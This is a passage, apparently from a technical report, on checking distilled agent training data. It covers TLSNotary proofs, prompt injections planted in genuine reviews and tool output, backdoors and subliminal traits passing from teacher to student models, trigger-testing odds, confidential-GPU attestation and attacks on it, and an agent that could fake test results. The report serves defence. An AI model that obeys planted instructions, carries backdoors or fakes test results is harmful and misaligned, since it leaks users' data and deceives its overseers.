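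1. The developer's program and the notary open the connection together. Neither can complete it alone.
2. The site responds as usual. Only the developer's program can read the text.
3. The notary signs a commitment, a short value that fixes the transcript without revealing it.
4. The developer shows the buyer the relevant parts and hides things like passwords. The buyer checks them against the notary's signature and the site's public key.

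This shows that the named server sent this response to this request. Proofs of computation do not, because, as *Binding Agent ID* (2025) explains, a proof that a program ran correctly is still valid if someone gave the program a false tool response. The buyer has to trust the notary, so a notary run by the developer gives the buyer little assurance. Public notaries exist, and several independent organisations could share the role.

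Grigor and colleagues measured the delay the notary adds to language model calls, using 500-byte requests and 1 KB responses. The notary added about 0.6 to 1.1 seconds to the first message. At that rate, 40,000 tool calls made one after another would take roughly 7 to 12 extra hours. By the 32nd message of a conversation, a call took about two to eight times as long as a direct one, because each request contained the whole conversation so far.

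Fetching a web page doesn't involve resending old messages, but pages are usually much larger than 1 KB. Set-up time grows with the amount of data a connection can carry. The public notary in the tests allowed downloads of only 16 KB per session, and the researchers' own notaries allowed 64 KB. TLSNotary therefore seems better suited to short tool responses, such as an order record, than to whole pages with images and scripts.

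The proof covers what the server sent, but a web agent often reads the text after a browser has run the page's scripts, which can change it. The buyer therefore needs the program that converted the server's response into the text the agent read. Grigor and colleagues' scheme identifies that program by its hash. A contractor can still load a page 20 times and keep the version he likes best, since every version would have a valid proof.

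The method can also authenticate the teacher's responses. A developer who connects directly to a provider that doesn't sign its responses could use it to show a buyer that the provider's server sent each one. If she connects through a relay, she could prove only what the relay sent. Grigor and colleagues sent their GPT-4o test requests to a service called RedPill, so those proofs would identify RedPill as the sender, not OpenAI. Like a provider's signature, the proof doesn't show which model produced the response.

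### When the genuine page is the problem

Authenticated observations can still contain malicious instructions, so developers need other measures against such instructions. For example, anyone who can post a product review can write an instruction to AI agents in it. The shop will send that review to every visitor, an archive will save it, and TLSNotary will prove that it came from the shop. Similarly, the output of the compromised logging tool in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments really did come from that tool, so a signature on it would have been valid.

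Limiting the teacher's sources is probably the most effective measure. A developer can restrict the teacher to approved sites and remove reviews and comments when the task doesn't need them. She can also replace the live web with a fixed set of documents. BrowseComp-Plus, one of the search collections that Prime Intellect describes, has 100,195 web documents and its own search tool. With a fixed set, an auditor can repeat every search, and the developer can screen the documents once, before the teacher reads any of them. However, the student sees less of the variety and mess of real websites.

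Isolation limits the damage if the teacher does obey. A container with invented customer data and no route to unapproved addresses can't leak anything real, and the log will show the blocked connection. A student trained on that run would still learn to attempt the call, so the developer has to discard or correct the run.

The program that records the run should also be outside the container. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) warns that an agent sharing its environment with the tests can edit or fake them. If the teacher replaced the test command with one that always prints "42 passed", action replay would print the same line again.

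Comparing independent captures of a page can reveal text that only some visitors receive. The developer could load each page from two networks, with different accounts and on different days, and look at passages that appear in only one copy. This would catch a site that shows special text to AI agents, or vandalism that lasted an hour, but not a malicious review that has been there for months. She would also have to ignore many harmless differences, because prices and advertisements change all the time. If both captures pass through the same proxy, whoever runs the proxy can alter both.

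Replay can help her decide whether a suspicious passage affected the teacher's behavior. *MemGym* (2026), a system for studying agents' memory, repeats a run's stored actions up to a chosen step and then lets the agent continue live from the same state. She could do this with and without the passage. If, over several attempts, the teacher consistently contacts the outside server when the passage is there and never when it is removed, the passage is almost certainly the cause. Each test takes several partial runs, which is practical for a few dozen suspicious records but not for every observation in 4,000 trajectories.

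## Can a second teacher do what a second compiler does?

An independent rebuild can't expose a corrupted compiler if it uses the same compiler. Programmers can detect the corruption by using a second compiler, and a trainer who doubts her teacher model could similarly use a second teacher. This helps with some problems, but the proof that makes the compiler method strong doesn't carry over to models.

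### A backdoor with no source code

Many compilers are written in the language they compile, so the old version of a compiler builds the new one. In a 1974 security evaluation of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force, Karger and Schell warned that an attacker could put a trap door in the Multics compiler that would survive even when someone recompiled the compiler (recounted in Wheeler, 2009, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*).

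Thompson (1984) made the attack famous in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his Turing Award lecture. He begins with a harmless example of how a compiler's binary can contain information that its source doesn't. He wanted his C compiler to accept `\v` as a name for the vertical tab character. The existing compiler didn't recognise the name, so he wrote the character's number, 11, in the source and compiled it. The new compiler accepted `\v`, so he could replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. After that, the number existed only in the binary, and each compiler copied it into the next one it compiled.

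The attack works in the same way:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that it recognises the Unix login program and makes it accept an extra password.
2. He adds a second change, which recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both changes into the result.
3. He compiles this source and installs the resulting file as the official compiler.
4. He deletes both changes from the source. Whenever anyone recompiles the clean source, the installed compiler puts them back.

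Reviewing the source finds nothing, and recompiling it doesn't help. Thompson concludes, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Attacks on compilers have also happened in practice. Wheeler describes Win32.Induc, a virus found in 2009 that modified Delphi compilers to infect every program they compiled.

### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, credits the basic idea of the defence to a short post by Henry Spencer in 1998. Suppose that $A$ is the suspect compiler, $s$ is its published source, and $T$ is a different compiler that can also compile $s$. Let $c(s, X)$ be the file that results when compiler $X$ compiles $s$. The tester first checks that $A$ can reproduce itself, so that $c(s, A) = A$. Then she compiles the source twice more and compares the final file with $A$:

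| Step | If $A$ is honest | If $A$ has Thompson's changes |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ compiles $s$ | Identical to $A$ | Identical to $A$, because the changes reinsert themselves |
| $T$ compiles $s$, giving $c(s,T)$ | A different file that works like $A$ | A different file that works as $s$ specifies |
| $c(s,T)$ compiles $s$, giving $c(s,c(s,T))$ | Identical to $A$ | Different from $A$ |

The files in the middle row differ from $A$ because two compilers almost never translate a large program into the same instructions. But they should behave alike. Wheeler gives the example of a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two C compilers will turn it into different files, and both files will print 4. Here the program is itself a compiler, so what it "prints" is another compiled file. If $A$ is an honest translation of $s$, then $A$ and $c(s,T)$ do the same thing, and they must produce the same output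 when they compile $s$:

$$c(s, c(s,T)) = c(s, A) = A$$

A match is strong evidence because the tester never runs $A$ while making the file on the left, so $A$ has no opportunity to interfere with it. Wheeler's dissertation proves the result formally under these main assumptions:

- $T$ translates everything in $s$ correctly, including any unusual language features.
- The compiler that $s$ describes is deterministic, and the options and libraries that affect its output are the same each time.
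- Neither $T$ nor the computer running the test does anything malicious that affects this result.
- The tester has genuine copies of $s$ and $A$, and an honest program for comparing files.

The third assumption requires less of $T$ than it may seem to. $T$ could put a backdoor in every login program it compiles and still be good enough for this test, since $s$ isn't a login program. It can also be slow, or run on a different kind of processor. To defeat the test, $T$ would have to recognise $s$ and insert the same changes $A$ contains. Silva and Pereira (2025) point out in *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* that the backdoor may survive if both compilers are compromised.

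Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler with a deliberate backdoor, which the test detected. A match shows only that the compiled file corresponds to its source. If the source contains a backdoor, as in the xz attack, the files will still match.

### Flaws that pass from one model to the next

Developers often use a student as the teacher for a later model, so a flaw in an early teacher could outlast that teacher, much like Thompson's password. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls and had each write number lists. For each teacher, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on its lists, had that copy write new lists to train the next copy, and continued for ten generations. Only the first teacher in each chain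 was trained on text about owls.

The first teachers mentioned owls every time they were asked to choose an animal. Their students did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. The trait fades, unlike Thompson's changes, which copy themselves exactly. But most of the loss occurs between the first teachers and their students, and Vo and colleagues can't tell whether the trait disappears or settles at a low level.

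These three lines are not typical. The researchers chose two of the starting teachers because most of their answers passed the numbers-only filter. In another line, the teacher answered mostly in words, so the filter removed most of its data and the trait disappeared. All the students also shared a base model and used LoRA, which favours subliminal learning.

A model could also have the trait without showing it. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, none of the 180 answers from the tenth generation mentioned an owl, but the models' internal activations had still shifted in the direction typical of the owl-loving teachers. Adding the tenth generation's shift to the original model made it mention owls in 18.9% of answers, even without the system prompt. A developer who tests a student under one prompt and then uses it as a teacher under another could miss a trait that it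 will pass on.

A student can also inherit a backdoor if the attacker designs it to transfer. The triggered deletion behavior that Dang and colleagues studied didn't pass to students, but *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) describes backdoors that do, including from a Llama 2 teacher to a Mistral student. These backdoors transfer more reliably across datasets if the attacker anticipates several datasets that the developer might use for distillation.

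Wheeler describes a related compiler trick called a pop-up attack. The attacker puts malicious code in the source of version 2 and removes it from version 3, but version 2 compiles version 3 and carries the code over. Someone who reviews only the first and latest sources sees nothing wrong. A model's documentation could mislead a buyer in the same way if it lists clean data for the current version but omits an earlier version that generated some of that data.

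### Why the identity test fails for models

Suppose a developer tries diverse double-compiling on a model anyway. Let $s$ be a training recipe, consisting of the base model, the code and the list of tasks, and let $c(s, X)$ be the student trained on demonstrations from teacher $X$. She could train a student $c(s, T)$ with a second teacher $T$, use that student as the teacher for another, $c(s, c(s, T))$, and compare the result with the suspect model $A$.

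The results would differ even if everyone were honest. A compiler's source specifies exactly what the compiler should do, so $T$ can only affect how the middle file does it. A training recipe doesn't specify how an agent should handle a kettle return. The middle student would learn that mostly from the demonstrations, so it would behave more like $T$ than like $A$. One honest teacher might ask about the refund before looking up the order and another might ask afterward, and the recipe allows both.

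If she included the demonstrations in $s$, the recipe would determine the student, and repeating the training would show that the student came from those demonstrations. But she was worried about the demonstrations themselves.

Rebuilding a teacher's weights is also hard, though how hard depends on the model. Training is arithmetic, so it should give identical weights if it is repeated with the same starting weights, data, data order, random seeds, software, hardware and order of additions. A small fine-tuning run can plausibly meet these conditions. Vo and colleagues did every run on a single rented GPU and published the versions of the libraries they used. If a contractor's teacher is a lightly fine-tuned public model, it is reasonable to ask the contractor for the data and settings so that an auditor can repeat the fine-tuning.

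A large commercial teacher's training data are usually secret, and rebuilding the model would cost about as much as the original training. An approximate rebuild isn't a good substitute, because an auditor who got a similar but different model couldn't tell whether chance or tampering explained the difference. Vo and colleagues fine-tuned eight teachers with the same recipe, changing only the random seed, which also determined the 90 training examples drawn from a common pool. All eight mentioned owls in every test answer, but the share of their number lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%.

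### The same weights in two programs

The compiler method applies best to the software that runs a model. The weights, input and seed together determine the output, apart from rounding, so they are like source code and the inference program is like a compiler. An auditor can replay the recorded trajectories in a second, independently written inference program. If the contractor's program secretly adds a sentence to the system prompt or changes how it picks tokens, the second program's output should differ from the record.

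The second program can be slow, just as $T$ can, so the auditor could use a short one that is easy to inspect. But he can't require an exact match between two programs that round differently. In the replay experiments described earlier, honest set-ups typically agreed on at least 95% to 98% of tokens, so the auditor has to tolerate some mismatches. He should also check how much code the programs share. If both use the same faulty library to format prompts, they will produce the same wrong output.

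### Asking other models about the teacher's actions

If the teacher's weights are themselves in doubt, the developer needs a different model. McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, proposes a method for generated code that starts from Thompson's lecture. Several models each write a solution to the same problem. Every other model $M_j$ then reads solution $c_i$, which consists of tokens $w_1, w_2, \ldots$, and calculates the average log probability it gives to each token:

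$$L(c_i, M_j) = \frac{1}{|c_i|} \sum_{k} \log P(w_k \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{k-1}, M_j)$$

A solution's score is the average of $-L$ over the other models. A low score means those models would have been fairly likely to write something similar, so the developer keeps the solution with the lowest score. If only one model has a backdoor, the others should assign its malicious code a low probability.

McDanel reports no experiment, and he notes that the malicious part has to be large relative to the whole because the score is an average. This is a serious problem for trajectories. If a teacher writes 2,000 tokens in a run, with an average surprisal of 0.4 under the other models, and 40 of them are replaced by a leak with a surprisal of 4.0 per token, the run's score rises only to 0.47, which could easily be normal variation. If the developer scores each tool call separately, the leak stands out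 at 4.0.

She could also compare actions instead of wording. At each step, two other models would read the same history and choose the next tool call. If both would close the case after the refund, but the teacher sends the customer's address to an outside server, someone should look at the run. Honest models will often disagree too, and if they do so on 10% of 40,000 actions, she has 4,000 to review. Checking only actions that send data out or can't be undone seems more practical.

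Disagreement works better as a reason to inspect a run than as an automatic filter. A filter that keeps whatever the other models find most likely will discard some unusual but good solutions. It also lets those models choose the training data, which is similar to how logit-linear selection transmits a trait. Agreement is also weak evidence against subliminal learning, since the plans from Dang and colleagues' deletion-prone teacher were ordinary plans that any model might have written.

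### Comparing students or whole datasets

For traits that spread over many records, the developer could have two unrelated teachers do the same tasks, train a student on each set, and give both students the same ambiguous test tasks. If one student deletes files on 35% of the test tasks and the other on 5%, she has found a difference that she wouldn't have found by reading the plans. She doesn't yet know which student is abnormal, because one teacher may be overcautious. A third teacher would help settle this. At the price reported in *SERA*, each additional set of 4,000 trajectories costs about $2,000 plus the cost of training, which seems reasonable for an agent that will handle customers' money.

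It may also be possible to compare the datasets without training anything. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) converted the answers in a biased dataset into numerical representations of their meaning, subtracted those of clean reference answers, and looked for the topic closest to the difference. The method scored 0.83 at identifying the hidden bias when they knew which model the attacker had used as a teacher, but only 0.46 when they didn't, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Different teachers seemed to express the same bias in different words.

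This is another reason to record the teacher's identity. It also makes a second teacher a less useful reference than a clean copy of the first. The experiment used short text answers, and trajectories would add a lot of tool output unrelated to the teacher.

### How many tests does a hidden trigger need?

None of these comparisons reveals a backdoor if the trigger never appears. Suppose that each random test includes the trigger with probability $p$. By the same reasoning as for a teacher that is sometimes destructive, a tester who wants a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once in $n$ independent tests needs

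$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Chance that a test includes the trigger | Tests needed | Cost at $0.52 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | $156 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | $1,560 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | $1.56 million |

An attacker can easily make $p$ much smaller than one in a million, for instance by using a phrase of several unrelated words as the trigger. The tester also has to notice the behaviour. If the backdoor works only half the time when the trigger is present, she needs about twice as many tests. Adding a second teacher doesn't reduce the number of tests needed, since both teachers behave normally until the trigger appears.

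Repeating the same prompt doesn't help much either. Vo and colleagues collected 300 answers from the original model, and none mentioned owls. For the questions they asked, this puts the model's rate of mentioning owls below 1.3% at 95% confidence. (The $3/p$ rule gives 1%; their figure is consistent with a two-sided interval.) But they asked 20 questions 15 times each. In a search for a trigger phrase in the question, the 300 answers would count as only 20 tests, which would be enough only if the trigger appeared in about 15% of questions.

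A tester can do much better by guessing what kind of trigger an attacker would use. The *SilentCall* backdoor was active only when the system date fell in a chosen year, so no number of tests run in other years would find it. If the tester sets the clock to a random year from the next 20 for each test, and the chosen year is among them, $p$ rises to 5%, and 60 tests are enough.

Diverse double-compiling avoids the problem. Thompson's second change has to activate whenever the compiler compiles its own source, or it would disappear from the next version. The tester therefore knows which input must trigger the attack and needs to test only that one.

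Similarly, a backdoored teacher can write leaks into the 4,000 trajectories only if its trigger appears while it is writing them. Other models can check the actions in all 4,000 finished trajectories without guessing the trigger, because any bad action is already in the record. The $3/p$ limit applies when the developer tests the teacher or the student on new tasks. It would also apply to a backdoor that passes to the student without leaving a visibly bad action in the data.

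### When the second teacher has the same fault

John Knight and Nancy Leveson had different programmers write programs to the same specification. If one program failed on an input, another was more likely than chance to fail on it too, perhaps because some parts of the specification were difficult for everyone. Wheeler had to answer an objection based on this result. He replies that the experiment covered a million test inputs, whereas his method depends on one fixed set of source code. Two compilers are also very unlikely to contain the same self-copying attack by accident. These arguments seem right for compilers, but a comparison of teachers covers thousands of different tasks, so it is much closer to Knight and Leveson's experiment.

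One reason teachers can fail together is common ancestry. Wheeler recommends that $A$ should never have compiled $T$, even during $T$'s initial development, and he considers an older version of $A$ a weaker check than a separate compiler. The equivalent rule for models would be that neither teacher has learned from the other's outputs. A buyer can seldom confirm this. If Anthropic's accusations are correct, models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax all learned partly from Claude, so teachers from those three companies and Anthropic would not be independent of one another.

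Teachers can also share training data. Developers train on much of the same public web text, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a simple backdoor. If similar documents are on a site whose text every developer collects, models with no common ancestor could learn the same trigger.

A poisoned environment is probably the simplest shared cause. If the shop's logging tool tells the agent to send out personal details, every teacher that uses the tool reads the same instruction. Suppose that each of three teachers obeys it with probability $q$, independently of the others, and the developer accepts whatever at least two of them do. The chance that the majority obeys is

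$$3q^2(1-q) + q^3$$

If $q$ is 10%, voting reduces the risk to 2.8%. If $q$ is 40%, the risk is still 35%, and if $q$ is 60%, the risk rises to 65%, which is worse than with a single teacher. The low figures are too optimistic if the teachers tend to fall for the same wording. The developer could give the second teacher a separately built copy of the environment with a different logging tool, but she won't think of replacing the tool unless she already suspects it.

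Some evidence suggests that different models' errors differ enough for voting to be useful. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that using committees of different models as judges improved resistance to prompt injection, and that the correlation between the models' errors was low enough for this to work in practice. But a judge chooses from a few verdicts, while an agent has many more possible actions, so even honest teachers may not reach a majority.

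### Mixing several teachers in one dataset

Instead of comparing teachers, a developer could train one student on data from all of them, hoping that the good teachers' data dilutes the bad one's. How well this works depends on the attack. Draganov and colleagues' phantom transfer, which hides a preference in ordinary answers, depended on the share of poisoned data. In their tests, the attack was as strong with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples as with 4,000 and 6,000. Dilution should therefore weaken this kind of hidden preference.

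In the earlier experiments, whether a student learned a backdoor from explicit examples depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. If four teachers each provide 1,000 of the 4,000 runs and one of them leaks data in 10% of its runs, the set contains 100 poisoned runs. That was enough to corrupt the student in Boisvert and colleagues' retail experiment, and the other 3,900 runs would do little to prevent it.

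*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested dilution against subliminal learning by replacing 5%, 10% or 20% of a biased teacher's data with data from the unbiased student model itself. Replacing more of the data reduced both the transfer of the bias and the student's improvement. The researchers used the student's own data because they think developers are unlikely to have several equally capable teachers with unrelated biases. That may be too pessimistic for routine customer service, where many models are good enough, but it is fair for the hardest tasks.

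The same researchers had more success with a different method. During training, they gave the student a system prompt that requested the unwanted trait, so that it would associate the trait with that prompt. They then removed the prompt for testing. The method hardly affected what the student learned about its tasks, but it worked better when the prompt named the trait more specifically. A developer would therefore have to identify the trait first, perhaps by comparing students from different teachers.

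*Defense via Consensus* (2026) proposes distillation from several teachers as a defence against subliminal learning. It cites deep partition aggregation, which divides a training set into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their outputs by vote. With one part per teacher, a bad teacher controls only one vote. Splitting the data at random might also help against ordinary poisoning. If 100 poisoned runs are spread over five parts, each student trains on about 20, which is below the 40 that had no effect on τ-bench. But each student also learns from only 800 runs, and an attacker who plants 500 poisoned runs gets about 100 into every part.

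Vo and colleagues say it is still an open question whether hidden traits survive in models that learn from many sources, each of which learned from others. Mixing can also make a trait harder to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that comparing a fine-tuned model with its base can reveal what the model was trained on, but that mixing in unrelated data made the traces much weaker. Before combining teachers, a developer should label each record with its teacher and train a small test student on each teacher's data.

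## Can secure hardware or cryptographic proofs replace repetition?

Replays, rebuilt environments and second teachers all require someone to run something again. A buyer can't do that if the teacher's weights are secret or a website has changed since the run. The alternative is for the original run to produce evidence that the buyer can check later without the weights. Secure hardware can do this with little extra computation, but the buyer has to trust the chip and anyone with physical access to it. Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust a chip but take far more computation.

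### Measuring and signing a program

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, isolates a program so that even the computer's operating system can't read or change it. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* explains, the hardware calculates a hash, called the measurement, of the exact program image it loads. On request, it signs a document containing the measurement, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Anyone can check the signature and compare the measurement with the value they expect.

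The document must also include a nonce, a fresh random number from the verifier, so that nobody can reuse an old document. It also includes a hash of the enclave's public key, which shows that the encrypted connection ends inside that enclave. The measurement is a hash, so it is informative only if someone has read the source code and can rebuild it to get the same value.

### One response on a confidential CPU and GPU

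A large teacher runs on GPUs, so the protection has to cover both the CPU and the GPUs. On the CPU, the program runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts. NVIDIA's recent GPUs have a matching mode, but the company has published few details of how it works. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) pieced together the design of the H100 by intercepting traffic between its parts.

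Suppose the teacher is about to call the return tool for the kettle:

1. The virtual machine starts, and the CPU measures it. The GPU starts too, and runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
2. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive from it the keys for all the traffic between them.
3. The GPU sends a signed report with 64 measurements of its firmware and settings. Its signing key depends on a secret that NVIDIA burned into the chip. The virtual machine compares the measurements with NVIDIA's published values and checks that NVIDIA hasn't revoked the certificates.
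4. The program loads the teacher's weights and hashes them.
5. The developer sends a nonce, checks the CPU's signed document, and sends the conversation so far over an encrypted connection.
6. The virtual machine encrypts the input again and puts it in a buffer that the host computer can see. The GPU checks that nobody has changed it, decrypts it in protected memory and calculates the answer. A counter stops the host from replaying old messages.
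7. The tool call comes back the same way, and the program signs it.

Steps 4 and 7 are up to whoever writes the program. The GPU's report covers firmware and settings, not the weights, which the program loads afterward. For each response, a careful program could sign

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_k\big(H(w),\ H(x),\ H(y),\ r,\ n\big)$$

where $w$ is the weights, $x$ the complete input including the system prompt, $y$ the output, $r$ the seed and settings, and $n$ the nonce. The CPU's document ties the key $k$ to the measured program. If a relay had added "You love owls" to the system prompt, $H(x)$ would not match the prompt in the developer's records.

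The nonce also helps date the response. If the nonce is a public random number, the response can't be older than that number, and an entry in a public log gives the latest possible date. The enclave's own clock is weaker evidence if it takes the time from the host.

### What confidential GPUs cost

Confidential mode slows the teacher down, but how much depends heavily on the software. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a loss of 4% to 8% on H100 GPUs. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured a larger slowdown on one H100, where ordinary mode produced 17.7% more tokens per second than confidential mode with Mistral-7B and 21.1% more with Qwen3-30B-A3B.

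*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a performance loss on the newer B200 of 1% to 3% with well-configured software and 30% to 40% with standard set-ups. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, but their explanation is specific enough to be convincing. Each command from the CPU to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. A test program that sent about 181 commands per generation step took 2.41 times as long in that mode, but 1.04 times as long when they recorded the whole step in advance as a single unit.

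If price is proportional to computing time, 4,000 trajectories that normally cost $2,000 would cost about $2,060 with a 3% overhead and $2,420 with a 21% overhead. Either price seems affordable for most developers.

The largest teachers need several GPUs, and secure hardware protects multi-GPU setups less completely. A thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, confirms that traffic between GPUs is unencrypted in the H100 generation's multi-GPU mode, so someone with physical access could compromise it. Blackwell GPUs encrypt that traffic, but *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that customers still can't get signed evidence about the software and routing tables that connect the GPUs.

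### An enclave for the relay

A developer who reaches a closed teacher through a relay can't put the teacher in an enclave, but the relay's operator can put part of the relay in one. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes a system called AEGIS that does this without the provider's help. The enclave holds only the code that handles requests and responses, while billing, logins and the choice of account stay on the operator's ordinary computer.

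The operator publishes the relay's source code and logs its measurement publicly. The developer, or her coding agent, reads the code and rebuilds it to check the measurement. A small program on her machine checks the enclave before each session and sends nothing if the check fails. The enclave forwards each request unchanged to a provider whose address is fixed in the measured image, so the operator can't redirect it to a cheaper model elsewhere.

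The researchers tried four attacks from the survey of malicious relays described earlier, including altered tool calls and attacks that wait for a trigger. All four worked on an ordinary relay and failed on AEGIS. For small requests, AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds, 2.0 more than the same relay without an enclave. At 5.7 milliseconds each, 40,000 responses would take about four minutes longer. A 1 MB request, which a long trajectory could reach, took 52 milliseconds longer.

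A developer has to trust only 851 lines of code, which is short enough to read. In a small test with ten planted flaws, one coding agent found eight and another found all ten. The flaws were isolated and the agents knew to look for problems, so they might well miss a carefully hidden one.

AEGIS protects the whole response, including the prose around the tool calls, which sign-c leaves unsigned. But it protects only the live connection, so a later buyer gets no signature to check, although the paper suggests adding signed receipts. Like sign-c, AEGIS assumes an honest provider.

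The operator can also make requests fail, and he can see the size and timing of the encrypted responses. The paper notes that an observer can sometimes reconstruct text from this information. He could therefore drop responses he doesn't like and wait for the developer's program to ask again. To limit this, the developer should log failed requests and look for patterns in them.

### Attacks on the hardware

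An attestation can be trusted only if the chip's signing key stays secret, and someone with physical access can steal such a key. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed this with *TEE.fail*, an attack they disclosed in October 2025, by placing a small device between a server's memory module and its slot. They built the device for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

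The attack works because these processors encrypt memory deterministically, so repeated values can produce the same ciphertext. Each signature uses a new secret number, whose bits determine which table entries the processor looks up. The researchers matched the encrypted values to work out the secret number for a single signature, which was enough to calculate the signing key.

With that key they could sign attestations for any program on any machine. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, and ran GPU programs without protection while passing the checks. A contractor who did this could write a trajectory by hand and deliver it with a valid signature.

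The chipmakers say they never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) calls them out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation. SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device* reports that both companies responded similarly to that attack. AMD has sometimes gone further than this policy. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for another attack that requires physical access.

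NVIDIA's position is less clear. Its white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" but sets a goal that devices on the PCIe and DDR memory buses "cannot leak data or code". *TEE.fail* uses such a device on the DDR bus. The memory belongs to the CPU, which Intel or AMD is supposed to protect, but an NVIDIA customer depends on both the CPU and the GPU.

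In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) objects that enclaves are supposed to resist physical access. Chuang and colleagues point out that vendors designed server enclaves for data centres where the operator guards the machines, but many customers use the enclaves to avoid trusting the operator.

For training data, the risk therefore depends mainly on who has the server. A relay operator who rents an enclave from a large cloud company can't easily reach the memory slots, but a contractor with his own server can. (The AEGIS prototype runs on Amazon's cloud.) The contractor could even steal a key from his server and use it to sign runs that he says took place in the cloud, so the buyer has to check which machine signed. Some deployments now verify a machine's location or accept only listed processors. That seems to be the best available measure, since Intel has indicated that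 it can't fix existing chips with an update.

Other attacks require only control of the host's software. TDXRay traces which parts of memory a confidential virtual machine uses, which can let a malicious host infer sensitive data. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says that careful programming inside the enclave can prevent this, while AMD's *TDXRay* describes the techniques as known and out of scope. These leaks harm privacy, but they wouldn't let anyone alter a trajectory unless they exposed a signing key.

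Tampering is more serious. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 leaves some information about commands unencrypted, so a malicious host might be able to reorder, repeat or omit them. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attack that flips bits in a GPU's memory and can change a model stored there. The researchers demonstrated the complete attack on only one GPU, and it may not work in confidential mode. But it shows a limit of step 4, because a hash that the program takes while loading the weights won't reveal later changes.

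### Proving a calculation without revealing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof of inference shows that a fixed set of weights turns a given input into a given output and reveals nothing else about the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment $C(w)$, a short value that fixes the weights $w$ without revealing them.

A single step from a model gives the idea. Suppose the provider multiplies secret weights by an input $x$ and adds up the results to get $y = w \cdot x$. It can prove this as follows:

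1. The provider picks a list of random numbers $u$, as long as $w$, and publishes $C(u)$ and $v = u \cdot x$.
2. The buyer picks a random number $c$.
3. The provider reveals $z = u + cw$.
4. The buyer checks that

$$C(z) = C(u) + c\,C(w), \qquad z \cdot x = v + c\,y$$

Some kinds of commitment allow this arithmetic without being opened. For example, let $w = (3, 5)$, $x = (2, 1)$ and $y = 11$. If $u = (7, 4)$, then $v = 18$. If the buyer picks $c = 2$, the provider reveals $z = (13, 14)$, and both sides of the second equation equal 40. If the provider had claimed $y = 12$, the right side would have been 42.

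The buyer learns nothing about $w$ from $z$, because the random $u$ hides it. (Real systems use remainders after division by a huge prime, which makes every value of $z$ equally likely.) The provider can cheat only by luck, because for a false $y$ only one value of $c$ would pass, and the provider has to fix $v$ before it knows $c$. If the provider instead calculates $c$ by hashing everything it has published so far, nobody has to take part live, and any later buyer can check the proof.

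A real model has billions of weights, and its later layers work on hidden values, so the provider has to prove a huge system of linked equations. Karvonen and colleagues list the cost for two systems:

| Year | Model | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | LLaMA-2-13B | 986 seconds to commit, 803 seconds to prove one forward pass |
| 2025 | LLaMA-2-7B | 2,646 seconds per token |

At the 2025 rate, 4,000 trajectories with 2,000 teacher tokens each would take about 670 years on the same equipment. The 2024 system might be much faster if one forward pass could cover a whole trajectory, as in a replay check. If the commitment is also reusable, 4,000 proofs would take about 37 days, or longer if the trajectories are long. Newer systems may well be faster, but Baser and colleagues (2026) still put the time for large language models at minutes per query. For now, proofs are probably practical for a small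 random sample of responses from a small teacher, but not for a whole dataset from a large one.

The proof also has to cover the sampler and its seed. Otherwise a contractor could write the text himself and prove only that the model had processed it. Activation fingerprints have this same weakness.

Baser and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation, in which the provider commits to the model's internal values and the buyer checks a selection of them. On LLaMA2, this adds only 0.97% to the provider's time. But the guarantee is statistical, because an error outside the selection can go unnoticed. The method also relies on a trusted party publishing the model, so it doesn't suit a provider who wants to keep the weights secret.

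### Manipulated weights and hostile pages

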